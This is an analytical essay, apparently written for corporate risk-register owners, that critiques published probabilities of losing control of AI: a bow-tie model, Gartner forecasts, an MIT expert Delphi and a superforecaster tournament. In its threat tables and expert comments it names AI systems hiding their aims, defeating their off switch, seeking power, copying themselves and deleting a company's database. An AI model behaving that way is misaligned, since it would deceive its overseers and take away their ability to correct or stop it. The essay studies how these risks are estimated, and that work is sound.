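| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values can no longer be corrected | 12% | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switch | 14% | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 0.45 × 0.55 = 24.8% | 2.5% |
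| Total | | | 12.4% |

The inputs are uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. They then picked a random value for each input from its range, calculated the total and repeated this 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8%, slightly above 12.4% because several of the threat ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

Adding the paths' probabilities is correct only if no two threats can both succeed. The researchers state this assumption, and it has little effect on the total here, which would be 11.8% if the threats were independent.

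The inputs are a much bigger worry. According to the table, the literature contains no direct figure for many of them, so the researchers inferred one. The 60% failure rate for containment, for example, comes from "medium-high" impressions of role-playing games in which one person tries to talk another into letting an AI out. The estimate for every barrier, whether a physical switch or an international treaty, has a range of exactly ten percentage points on either side.

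Some of the sources are estimates of the final answer. The 18% for power-seeking comes partly from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of human extinction, and the table cites the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI in support of several inputs. The researchers then count the result's agreement with expert estimates in its favour, but this agreement is unsurprising because the inputs already draw on experts' conclusions.

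The last threat doesn't clearly belong in the calculation either. It concerns people who turn an AI that works as intended into a weapon, and it accounts for a fifth of the total.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The published interval is 3.1 percentage points wide. It is narrow mostly because the inputs are assumed to vary independently, though the researchers present the narrowness as a sign of consistency and robustness.

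The left side of the diagram has 23 uncertain inputs: six threat rates and 17 barrier failure rates. When the computer draws each one separately, a high value for one tends to coincide with a low value for another, and the errors cancel. The 90% range for the hidden-aims path alone is about a third above and below its average. For the six paths added together, it is only about 15% either way. Adding more paths would narrow the range further, even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

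Uncertainty about AI doesn't cancel out like that, because if current alignment methods turn out to be worse than experts think, they will be worse on every path that relies on them. Only 11 of the table's 17 barriers are distinct. The same alignment barrier appears on three paths, and so do the same controls on computing power. Yet the method apparently draws a separate value each time a barrier appears, as if alignment research could turn out well for one threat and badly for another in the same world.

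The researchers' own sensitivity test shows the effect. With the barriers unchanged, the result was 8.2% when all six threat rates were set to their lowest values and 17.9% when all six were set to their highest. That range is three times as wide as the published interval, although the test varied only 6 of the 23 inputs. Readers can easily try other assumptions with the same table.

| Assumption | Probability of losing control by 2070 |
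|---|---|
| All inputs vary independently (published 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All threat rates at their lowest or highest values, barriers unchanged | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All 23 inputs rise and fall together (90% interval) | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Inputs at their most likely values, but the barriers on a path fail together | 37.7% |

The third row is an extreme case, since some of the inputs are surely only weakly related. A fair interval would lie between those in the first and third rows.

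The fourth row involves a different kind of dependence, in which one barrier's failure makes the next one's more likely. This could happen even if we knew every failure rate exactly. An AI that can hide its aims during training may well be able to hide them from the people who inspect it. In the table, the three barriers against hidden aims fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 13.5%. If the strongest barrier fails only when the other two also fail, all three fail together 45% of the time. Making the same assumption on every path triples the total. This is also an extreme case, but it moves the estimate itself well outside the interval that was supposed to contain it.

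With 1,000 draws, the average is already within about a tenth of a percentage point of the value the model's assumptions imply. A million draws would narrow that gap, but wouldn't make the assumptions any more accurate.

The ranges may also be too narrow. The widest of the 23, for misuse, runs from 5% to 15%, a factor of three. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, also multiplied a chain of uncertain probabilities but let them vary by orders of magnitude, and reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty is that large, and preferred to show the whole distribution. The two models define their outcomes differently, so 1.6% doesn't refute 12.8%, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat 12.8% as accurate to a decimal place.

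### A severity score with the wrong label

The researchers also used the right side of the bow-tie to estimate how severe a loss of control would be if it happened. They report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and conclude that measures to limit the damage would work in most scenarios. A reader would naturally take this to mean that losing control of AI would be fairly mild.

The table contradicts this. For each of the six consequences, the method multiplies the chance that its barriers fail by its severity score, and these products add up to 14.1. The method also multiplies by the probability of the top event, 12.8%, which gives 1.80, very close to the published 1.85. So the published figure is unconditional and already includes the 87% chance that humans never lose control.

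Dividing the published score by 12.8% doesn't fix it, because the result is 14.1 on a 10-point scale. It exceeds 10 because the model adds the severities of consequences that can happen together. The table implies that if humans did lose control, an average of 1.6 of the six consequences would follow, with an average severity of 8.7. If the consequences are independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one. A government that relied on the published score would conclude that its emergency measures were adequate, although the inputs suggest they are not.

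The published severity range, 1.75 to 1.96, is also proportionally narrower than the range for the probability used to calculate it. The simulation apparently held that probability fixed at this step, so the severity range leaves out one more source of uncertainty.

Readers can find these problems only because the researchers published their inputs and assumptions, including a warning that barriers might fail together. Gartner's press release contains no calculation for them to check. A register owner could reasonably reuse the bow-tie's structure with local threats and barriers, and replace the numbers.

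### Detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it, yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this conjunction effect in 1983. In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

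Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate (a geometric mean) was higher, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%, because the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

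Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer argue that many participants don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and the error is much less common when the question asks for a number of cases instead. This is a serious objection to the Linda problem, but it is less persuasive when applied to the forecasters, who were asked for a probability and never saw the two versions side by side.

Gartner's prediction has the same structure as the Polish question. Most people would struggle to put a number on a statement as general as "infrastructure in a G20 country shuts down", but "a misplaced decimal in an AI system blacks out a country" gives them a specific cause and a sequence of events to picture. An analyst can guard against the effect by first asking for the probability of a shutdown from any cause, then asking what share of shutdowns misconfigured AI would cause.

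### Lists of scenarios

Dividing a risk into scenarios can itself raise its estimated probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students in 1994 how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Naming specific causes brings to mind possibilities that people overlook when they judge the whole category. A bow-tie with six named threats can raise a total in the same way, and one with twelve might raise it further.

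People can also underestimate the risks that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" 7.8%. The researchers then removed several major branches, which should have raised that figure to 46.8%, but people who saw the shorter diagram gave it only 14%. Car mechanics did little better. The bow-tie study has no "all other threats" branch.

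Consultants often present three or four scenarios and ask a board to divide 100% among them. This stops the total from exceeding 100%, but people tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005. If the scenarios are "AI pays off", "AI disappoints" and "AI escapes control", each starts at 33%. If the consultant splits the first two into five kinds of ordinary business outcome, "AI escapes control" starts at 17%, though nothing about the AI has changed.

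The exercise also assumes that exactly one scenario will happen, but AI could easily bring benefits for three years and then escape control in the fourth. A register owner should ask for the probability of each defined event separately, and require the probabilities to total 100% only when the outcomes exclude each other and cover every possibility.

### Words that readers turn into different numbers

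In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

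Publishing a definition for each word only partly solves the problem. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested readers on sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a percentage range to terms such as "very likely". Readers took the strong terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu's group found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

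Gartner's press release uses "will" in the prediction, "may" in Voster's quotation and "could" in the power-grid example. A reader could use that text to defend almost any probability. If a company wants words like these in its register for its board, it should print the number next to them.

### Starting without a base rate

Neither the Gartner press release nor the bow-tie study starts from a count of past events. People tend to neglect such counts even when they have them. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some participants knew that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while others were given the reverse numbers. Both sets of participants gave almost the same answers.

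AI shutting down national infrastructure has no base rate, but parts of the problem do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 19 G20 countries together have ten very large infrastructure outages a year, that mistakes in software or settings cause one in five of them, and that a machine-learning system causes one in twenty of those. That comes to 0.1 events a year. The chance of at least one between Gartner's announcement and the end of 2028 is about 25%, or about 17% if the deadline is the end of 2027.

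These results are no better than their inputs, and the last fraction is likely to grow as operators install more AI. But an engineer who thinks one in twenty is too high can explain why, and everyone can see how much the answer changes. When a forecaster writes only that something "will" happen, the engineer can dispute only the conclusion.

### Firms that sell the remedy

Gartner's press release describes a danger, lists measures against it, directs clients to a further report and advertises six security conferences. In highlights from one of its events, Gartner (2025) paired the prediction about "death by AI" claims with advice to create contingency funds. An old Gartner annual report describes research and consulting as channels for selling findings from the same body of work.

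Technology sellers can use such predictions too. HP reprinted *Predicts 2011* in a publication of its own. The report forecast more than $2 billion in revenue from software that looks for patterns in data. In a notice on the reprint, Gartner states that it produces its research independently of its shareholders and that the reprint does not endorse HP's products.

The predictions may still be right. People who profit from warning about a risk can be correct about it, and companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, to make failures sound unlikely. The problem is that a false alarm would do Gartner little harm. If nothing happens by 2028, few people will remember the press release, but if a country loses power, Gartner can cite it for years.

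Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help much. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the other person knew about the incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company that wants to use a consultancy's number should therefore ask for the definition, the base rate and the results of all the firm's earlier predictions on the subject, and get the probability from someone whose pay does not depend on the answer.

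## The MIT Delphi of 272 experts

A register owner who wants a probability from people with less commercial interest in the answer could use a university study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average answer was 21.5%. The core researchers work at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland, and declare no competing interests. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence the analysis.

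The researchers used a Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The Delphi is one of the oldest formal methods of collecting expert opinion, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well it works.

### What Delphi does to a group's answers

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. In their experiment, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, and between rounds the researchers circulated facts and considerations that the experts had raised. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the last from 167 to 360, but nobody ever found out whether the final answers were right. Secrecy delayed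 publication until 1963.

The experts had clearly converged, but that does not make their estimates accurate. Anonymity prevents a senior person's title from settling an argument, and written reasons let one expert with rare knowledge persuade the others. But an expert who sees that most of the group said 10% may also move towards 10% for that reason alone.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in 1999. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of people who had not interacted; they were less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warned that many experiments had used students and simplified versions of the method. Fred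 Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods and that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong gave 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on eight, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

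Delphi is therefore probably a modest improvement on a meeting. The experiments could measure accuracy only because their questions had known answers. Feedback helps most when somebody in the group knows something the others don't, so if no expert knows how likely AI is to escape control, the experts can't learn it from further rounds.

### How the researchers got their numbers

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through a database of contacts, participants' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The database and participants' nominations produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, which implies that about 109 of the 272 experts came through professional networks or the public form. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance, but did not have to pass a test of forecasting skill.

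Participants selected the risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for the five years to September 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The 21.5% is the mean number of points that experts put in the catastrophic box under business as usual.

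That figure is easy to misread. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a page of charts from the same project, captions such bars "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but the experts divided 100 points among the options rather than choosing one. The mean would be 21.5 points if every expert gave catastrophe 21.5, or if about a fifth of them gave it all 100 and the rest gave it none. A register owner would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

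The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. The feedback included histograms, the experts' comments and a language model's summary of those comments. In the published example, on misalignment, the summary of 12 comments included the phrase "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations, which is a fairly strong push toward one view from so few comments. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the expert had reconsidered it.

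The feedback led some experts to revise their scores. One did so for competition between AI developers after reading comments that linked it to corner-cutting on safety. The headline means don't show how far the panel's scores moved overall, or in which direction. The researchers have made their data public, and anyone who wants to put one of these figures in a register should compare the rounds first.

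### The figures that bear on control

Four of the risks are especially relevant to control failures or to the conditions that make them more likely.

| Risk | Experts who selected it | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
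| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The highest figure is for "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation. The harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction, so the figure is not an estimate of loss of control. It would include, for example, a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen.

The category closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the researchers shorten to AI misalignment. They report that the figure falls by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, which implies about 17% under business as usual.

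Even that category covers very different events. One expert included a coding agent that deletes a company's database while pursuing a subtask, and imagined the same happening to an aviation authority's passenger records. Another expected many narrow systems, each maximising something like profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms. A third expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned model mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Others thought the risk implausible with current designs. All answered before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might answer differently now.

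At a constant rate, 17% over five years is about 3.7% a year, and 9% is about 1.9%. Every percentage in the table, with or without mitigations, scores 4 on the British register's likelihood scale.

Both scenarios are also conditional, while a register needs a probability that reflects what governments and companies are likely to do. A risk manager who put the chance of pragmatic mitigations at 60% would calculate 0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 9%, or 12.2%. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so each expert had to imagine their own package, and the 8-point fall doesn't measure the effect of any particular safeguard a firm could buy.

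Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study shows what experts think deserves attention and doesn't predict that the risks will definitely occur.

The project's publicity is less cautious. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The paper's examples come from dam safety, where engineers have failure records and physical models to work from. A government may reasonably act on expert belief when it has nothing better, but it should not assume that 10% in this survey and 10% in a dam inspection rest on similar evidence.

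### Twenty points in every box

Dividing 100 points among five boxes suggests a starting answer of 20 points each. Fox and Clemen's research on equal shares, cited earlier for consultants' scenarios, also applies here. They called the effect partition dependence, because the probability people give an event depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities. In five studies, they found it for named events and for numerical ranges. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading specialists in decision analysis were susceptible.

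A large panel doesn't solve the problem, because the boxes bias everyone towards the same answer, so their errors don't cancel. Financial incentives don't reliably solve it either. In 2013 Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues found the same bias in the prices of prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes.

The average of 21.5% is close enough to the equal share of 20% to suggest that experts were pulled towards it, but such a pull alone cannot raise an average above 20%. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and the expert's real belief, where the weight on the equal share, w, is the strength of the pull.

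Stated probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

If w is 0.25 for everybody, the model gives these results.

| Stated probability of catastrophe | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities, business as usual) | 22.0% |
| 17% (misalignment, business as usual) | 16.0% |
| 12% (dangerous capabilities, mitigated) | 9.3% |
| 9% (misalignment, mitigated) | 5.3% |
| 5% (the minimum for all 24 risks, mitigated) | 0% |

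The pull hardly affects the headline figure, but it has a much larger effect on the finding that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. An expert who believed a catastrophe was impossible would still state 5%. The pull would also make mitigations look less effective than the experts believe they are.

The equal shares could also inflate the headline figure by pulling some experts' answers more than others'. Suppose half the experts believe 2% but give the equal shares a weight w of 0.9, while the other half believe 25% and ignore the boxes. The average answer across all the experts would be 21.6%, although their average belief is 13.5%.

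The study contains some evidence both for and against the idea that experts tended to spread their points evenly across the severity levels. One of the 24 risks is harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover. Several experts said their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the framing, not a judgment about the risk, yet it also got at least 5% for catastrophe. We would expect this if confused experts spread their points across the scale. But some experts clearly did not split their points evenly. One put 70 points on "substantial" harm from discrimination and 30 on "severe", and another gave a 40% probability to catastrophe from governance failure.

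The public data can be used for a simple check: counting how many experts gave about 20 points to every box. A better test would be a new survey that randomly assigns half the experts to a version with "catastrophic" split into two boxes, for example at 10 million deaths. An expert who divided the points equally would then give catastrophe two boxes in six, or 33%, instead of one in five. If this half also gave catastrophe a higher combined probability than the other half did, the answers would depend partly on the number of boxes. A yes-or-no question would have the same problem, since an equal split gives 50%. An analyst can instead ask in two or three formats and see whether the answers agree.

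### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech notes that experts had to use the highest level when several kinds were possible. An outcome therefore counts as catastrophic if it meets any one of ten criteria, such as killing more than a million people, causing more than $100 billion in financial losses, or bringing about global democratic collapse.

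These thresholds are far from equivalent. US federal agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would represent over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more than $100 billion of damage, but none is generally considered a civilisational catastrophe. Two experts who agree completely may therefore give different probabilities, one 20% because AI might cause that much financial loss and the other 2% because a million deaths seem very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

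It is also unclear whether the financial threshold refers to one event or to the total over five years. One expert wrote that losses from AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks do more than $10 billion of damage every year. The change left no category for losses between those two amounts.

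Taken literally, the survey question is about the worst harm that a risk will cause anywhere in the world, but some experts seem to have answered a different question. One expert wrote that mitigations would shift the effects of toxic content towards "minor" and "substantial" harm. "Minor" harm involves no deaths, and another expert pointed out that toxic content had already caused deaths, so the first was probably thinking about a typical incident. Reading the question that way makes no sense for catastrophic harm, because if 5% of incidents were catastrophic, they would kill millions of people every year. An average that mixes the two readings has no clear meaning, however many rounds the experts go through.

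### Means, medians and who answered

For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, but we can estimate that from it.

A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so the standard error here is about 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by the square root of 120, the number of experts who selected the risk, gives a standard deviation of about 26 points, which is larger than the mean. Experts could not give negative points, so many must have given catastrophe very few points and some a great many.

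If the answers roughly follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, the median would be about 9%, or about 12% if only about 95 of the 120 experts answered in the last round. Either way, around half the specialists may have put the chance at roughly 10% or less, though a register owner should check this against the public data. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophe, and they did not test these estimates for consensus.

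The mean of 21.5% is the probability a person would hold after giving every expert an equal chance of being right. It is reasonable to use in an expected-loss calculation, which should give some weight to a well-informed minority who see great danger. But someone who reads that "experts put the chance at 21.5%" may assume this was a typical opinion, and it probably wasn't.

The experts also selected themselves twice, by joining the survey and then by choosing which risks to rate. People who worry about AI are more likely to spend hours on a survey about its dangers, and people who think misalignment is a fantasy seldom specialise in it. Suppose the 125 experts who rated misalignment averaged 17% and the other 147 would have averaged 8%. The average for the whole panel would then be 12.1%.

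Specialists may still be the better judges. Some of them presumably entered the field because the evidence convinced them, and outsiders might give lower numbers because they have never looked at it. Self-selection makes the direction of the bias easy to guess, but the researchers would have to measure its size. They could do so by asking randomly chosen participants to rate risks outside their own fields, and by comparing the experts they invited with those who nominated themselves.

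The survey asked all 272 experts, whatever their specialism, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Dangerous capabilities had the highest severity among its own raters, but only 21.6% of the full panel chose it, fewer than chose weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation or disinformation. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern and 20th for severity. Concern and severity are different measures, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the ranking clearly depends on who answers and what they are asked. Forecasters with proven records have also given much lower probabilities, though for stricter definitions of catastrophe.

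### Why the 24 risks cannot be added up

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against combining these figures into an overall one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Adding them would give at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating them as 18 separate 10% chances would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but would wrongly assume that the risks are independent.

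The entries overlap a lot. Suppose a developer rushes a model to market to beat a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and the model pursues its own goal and helps release a pathogen. That one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is a risk "that creates other risks", so it is partly a cause of the other entries.

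These percentages are therefore unsuitable as threat rates in a bow-tie model. The model would count the same disaster several times, and it would multiply barrier failure rates by estimates in which the experts had already allowed for some existing safeguards.

### What a register can take from the study

The ranking is useful for broad comparisons, but not for fine ones. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the severity score is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the points experts gave each level. The top five risks score between 3.44 and 3.49, a gap that moving 5 of the 100 points up one level would close. The score also treats every step between levels as equal, although for most of the scale each step is a hundredfold increase in financial loss. A register owner can conclude that dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks deserve early attention, but not that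 one ranks above the other.

The experts' reasons may be more useful to a company than their numbers. The comment about the deleted database describes a failure that almost any firm with coding agents could have, and it raises questions about backups and permissions that staff can answer quickly. Another expert pointed out that a bank's fraud detection can fail if its supplier's infrastructure goes down or the underlying model gets worse. A firm can turn comments like these into scenarios and ask its own experts to estimate them. The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 industries were and put finance near the top.

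The spread of opinion belongs in the register too. A board would learn much more from the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, which anyone can calculate from the raw data, than from the mean and its narrow interval.

A firm can't get its own likelihood of a control failure from the study. A $10 million failure falls in the "substantial" level, which covers financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, but a loss of that size somewhere in the world is close to certain over five years. None of the results for the 24 risks would help a firm decide whether to buy the monitoring tool in the earlier example.

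A firm that wants to mention the study could add this note beside its own estimate: "In late 2025, AI risk specialists with no tested forecasting record gave a mean probability of about 17% that, without new safeguards, misalignment would cause a global catastrophe by September 2030. We did not use this figure to set our likelihood."

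## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the LEAP panel

The members of the MIT panel had no tested record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people questions about global catastrophe and had them argue over the answers. About half were subject specialists. The others were superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy record in earlier tournaments. They had earned that record mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

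The institute's event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to write down their reasons. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and their definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

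These are the median answers at the end. In the rows about a single cause, the experts are specialists in that cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
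| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which unlike AI have a long physical record, at about 0.004%. This agreement suggests that the gap on AI isn't simply due to experts being worse at handling small numbers.

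### What four months of argument changed

The organisers paid cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Some arguments were unproductive. For example, Karger recalled experts who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

In the first, private stage, the median probability of extinction by AI was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because the participants were also reading the news. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts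 of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The format may be partly to blame. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

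The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people, half-expecting better conversations to close the gap. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. After each participant had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the two groups mostly understood each other's arguments but still disagreed. The researchers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides together. The best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

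One of those questions is still useful for a register: whether an independent body would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, but said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A finding that would change their estimate this much belongs on any list of events that trigger an early revision.

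### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk forecasting as a field with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy. A tournament's organizers cannot wait until 2100 to pay the winners, and they could not pay them after human extinction. The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

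In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster believes that the others are competent and trying to find the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to work it out carefully.

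The argument depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or they could all skip the modelling and say zero. In both cases, nobody gains by switching alone. Agreement on zero is unstable only if the others know that at least one person will always do the modelling.

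Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy that bias. They may put in little effort, or collude with a friend in the other group. They may leave out something they know because they doubt that the other group knows it. The paper proposes large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

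This is a serious obstacle for a company. If the other team has five people, the chance that they all miss the fact is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An engineer who alone knows that an agent's access controls are broken would then do better by forecasting as though the controls worked, even though the register should capture that engineer's real opinion.

The method did well in a randomised test. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that its prizes would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the accuracy group (−0.53) and the closeness group (−0.52) did about equally well, and both did better than the control group (−0.34). On a second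 measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly but significantly better than the closeness group.

That experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on questions with answers a few weeks away, but not that a group's median is close to the truth about 2100. In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This doesn't establish that the lower probabilities are more accurate, because most people overestimate how widely others share their views, so someone with an unusual opinion will tend to score badly whether or not the opinion is correct. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

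### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people again, using a different form. It listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million.

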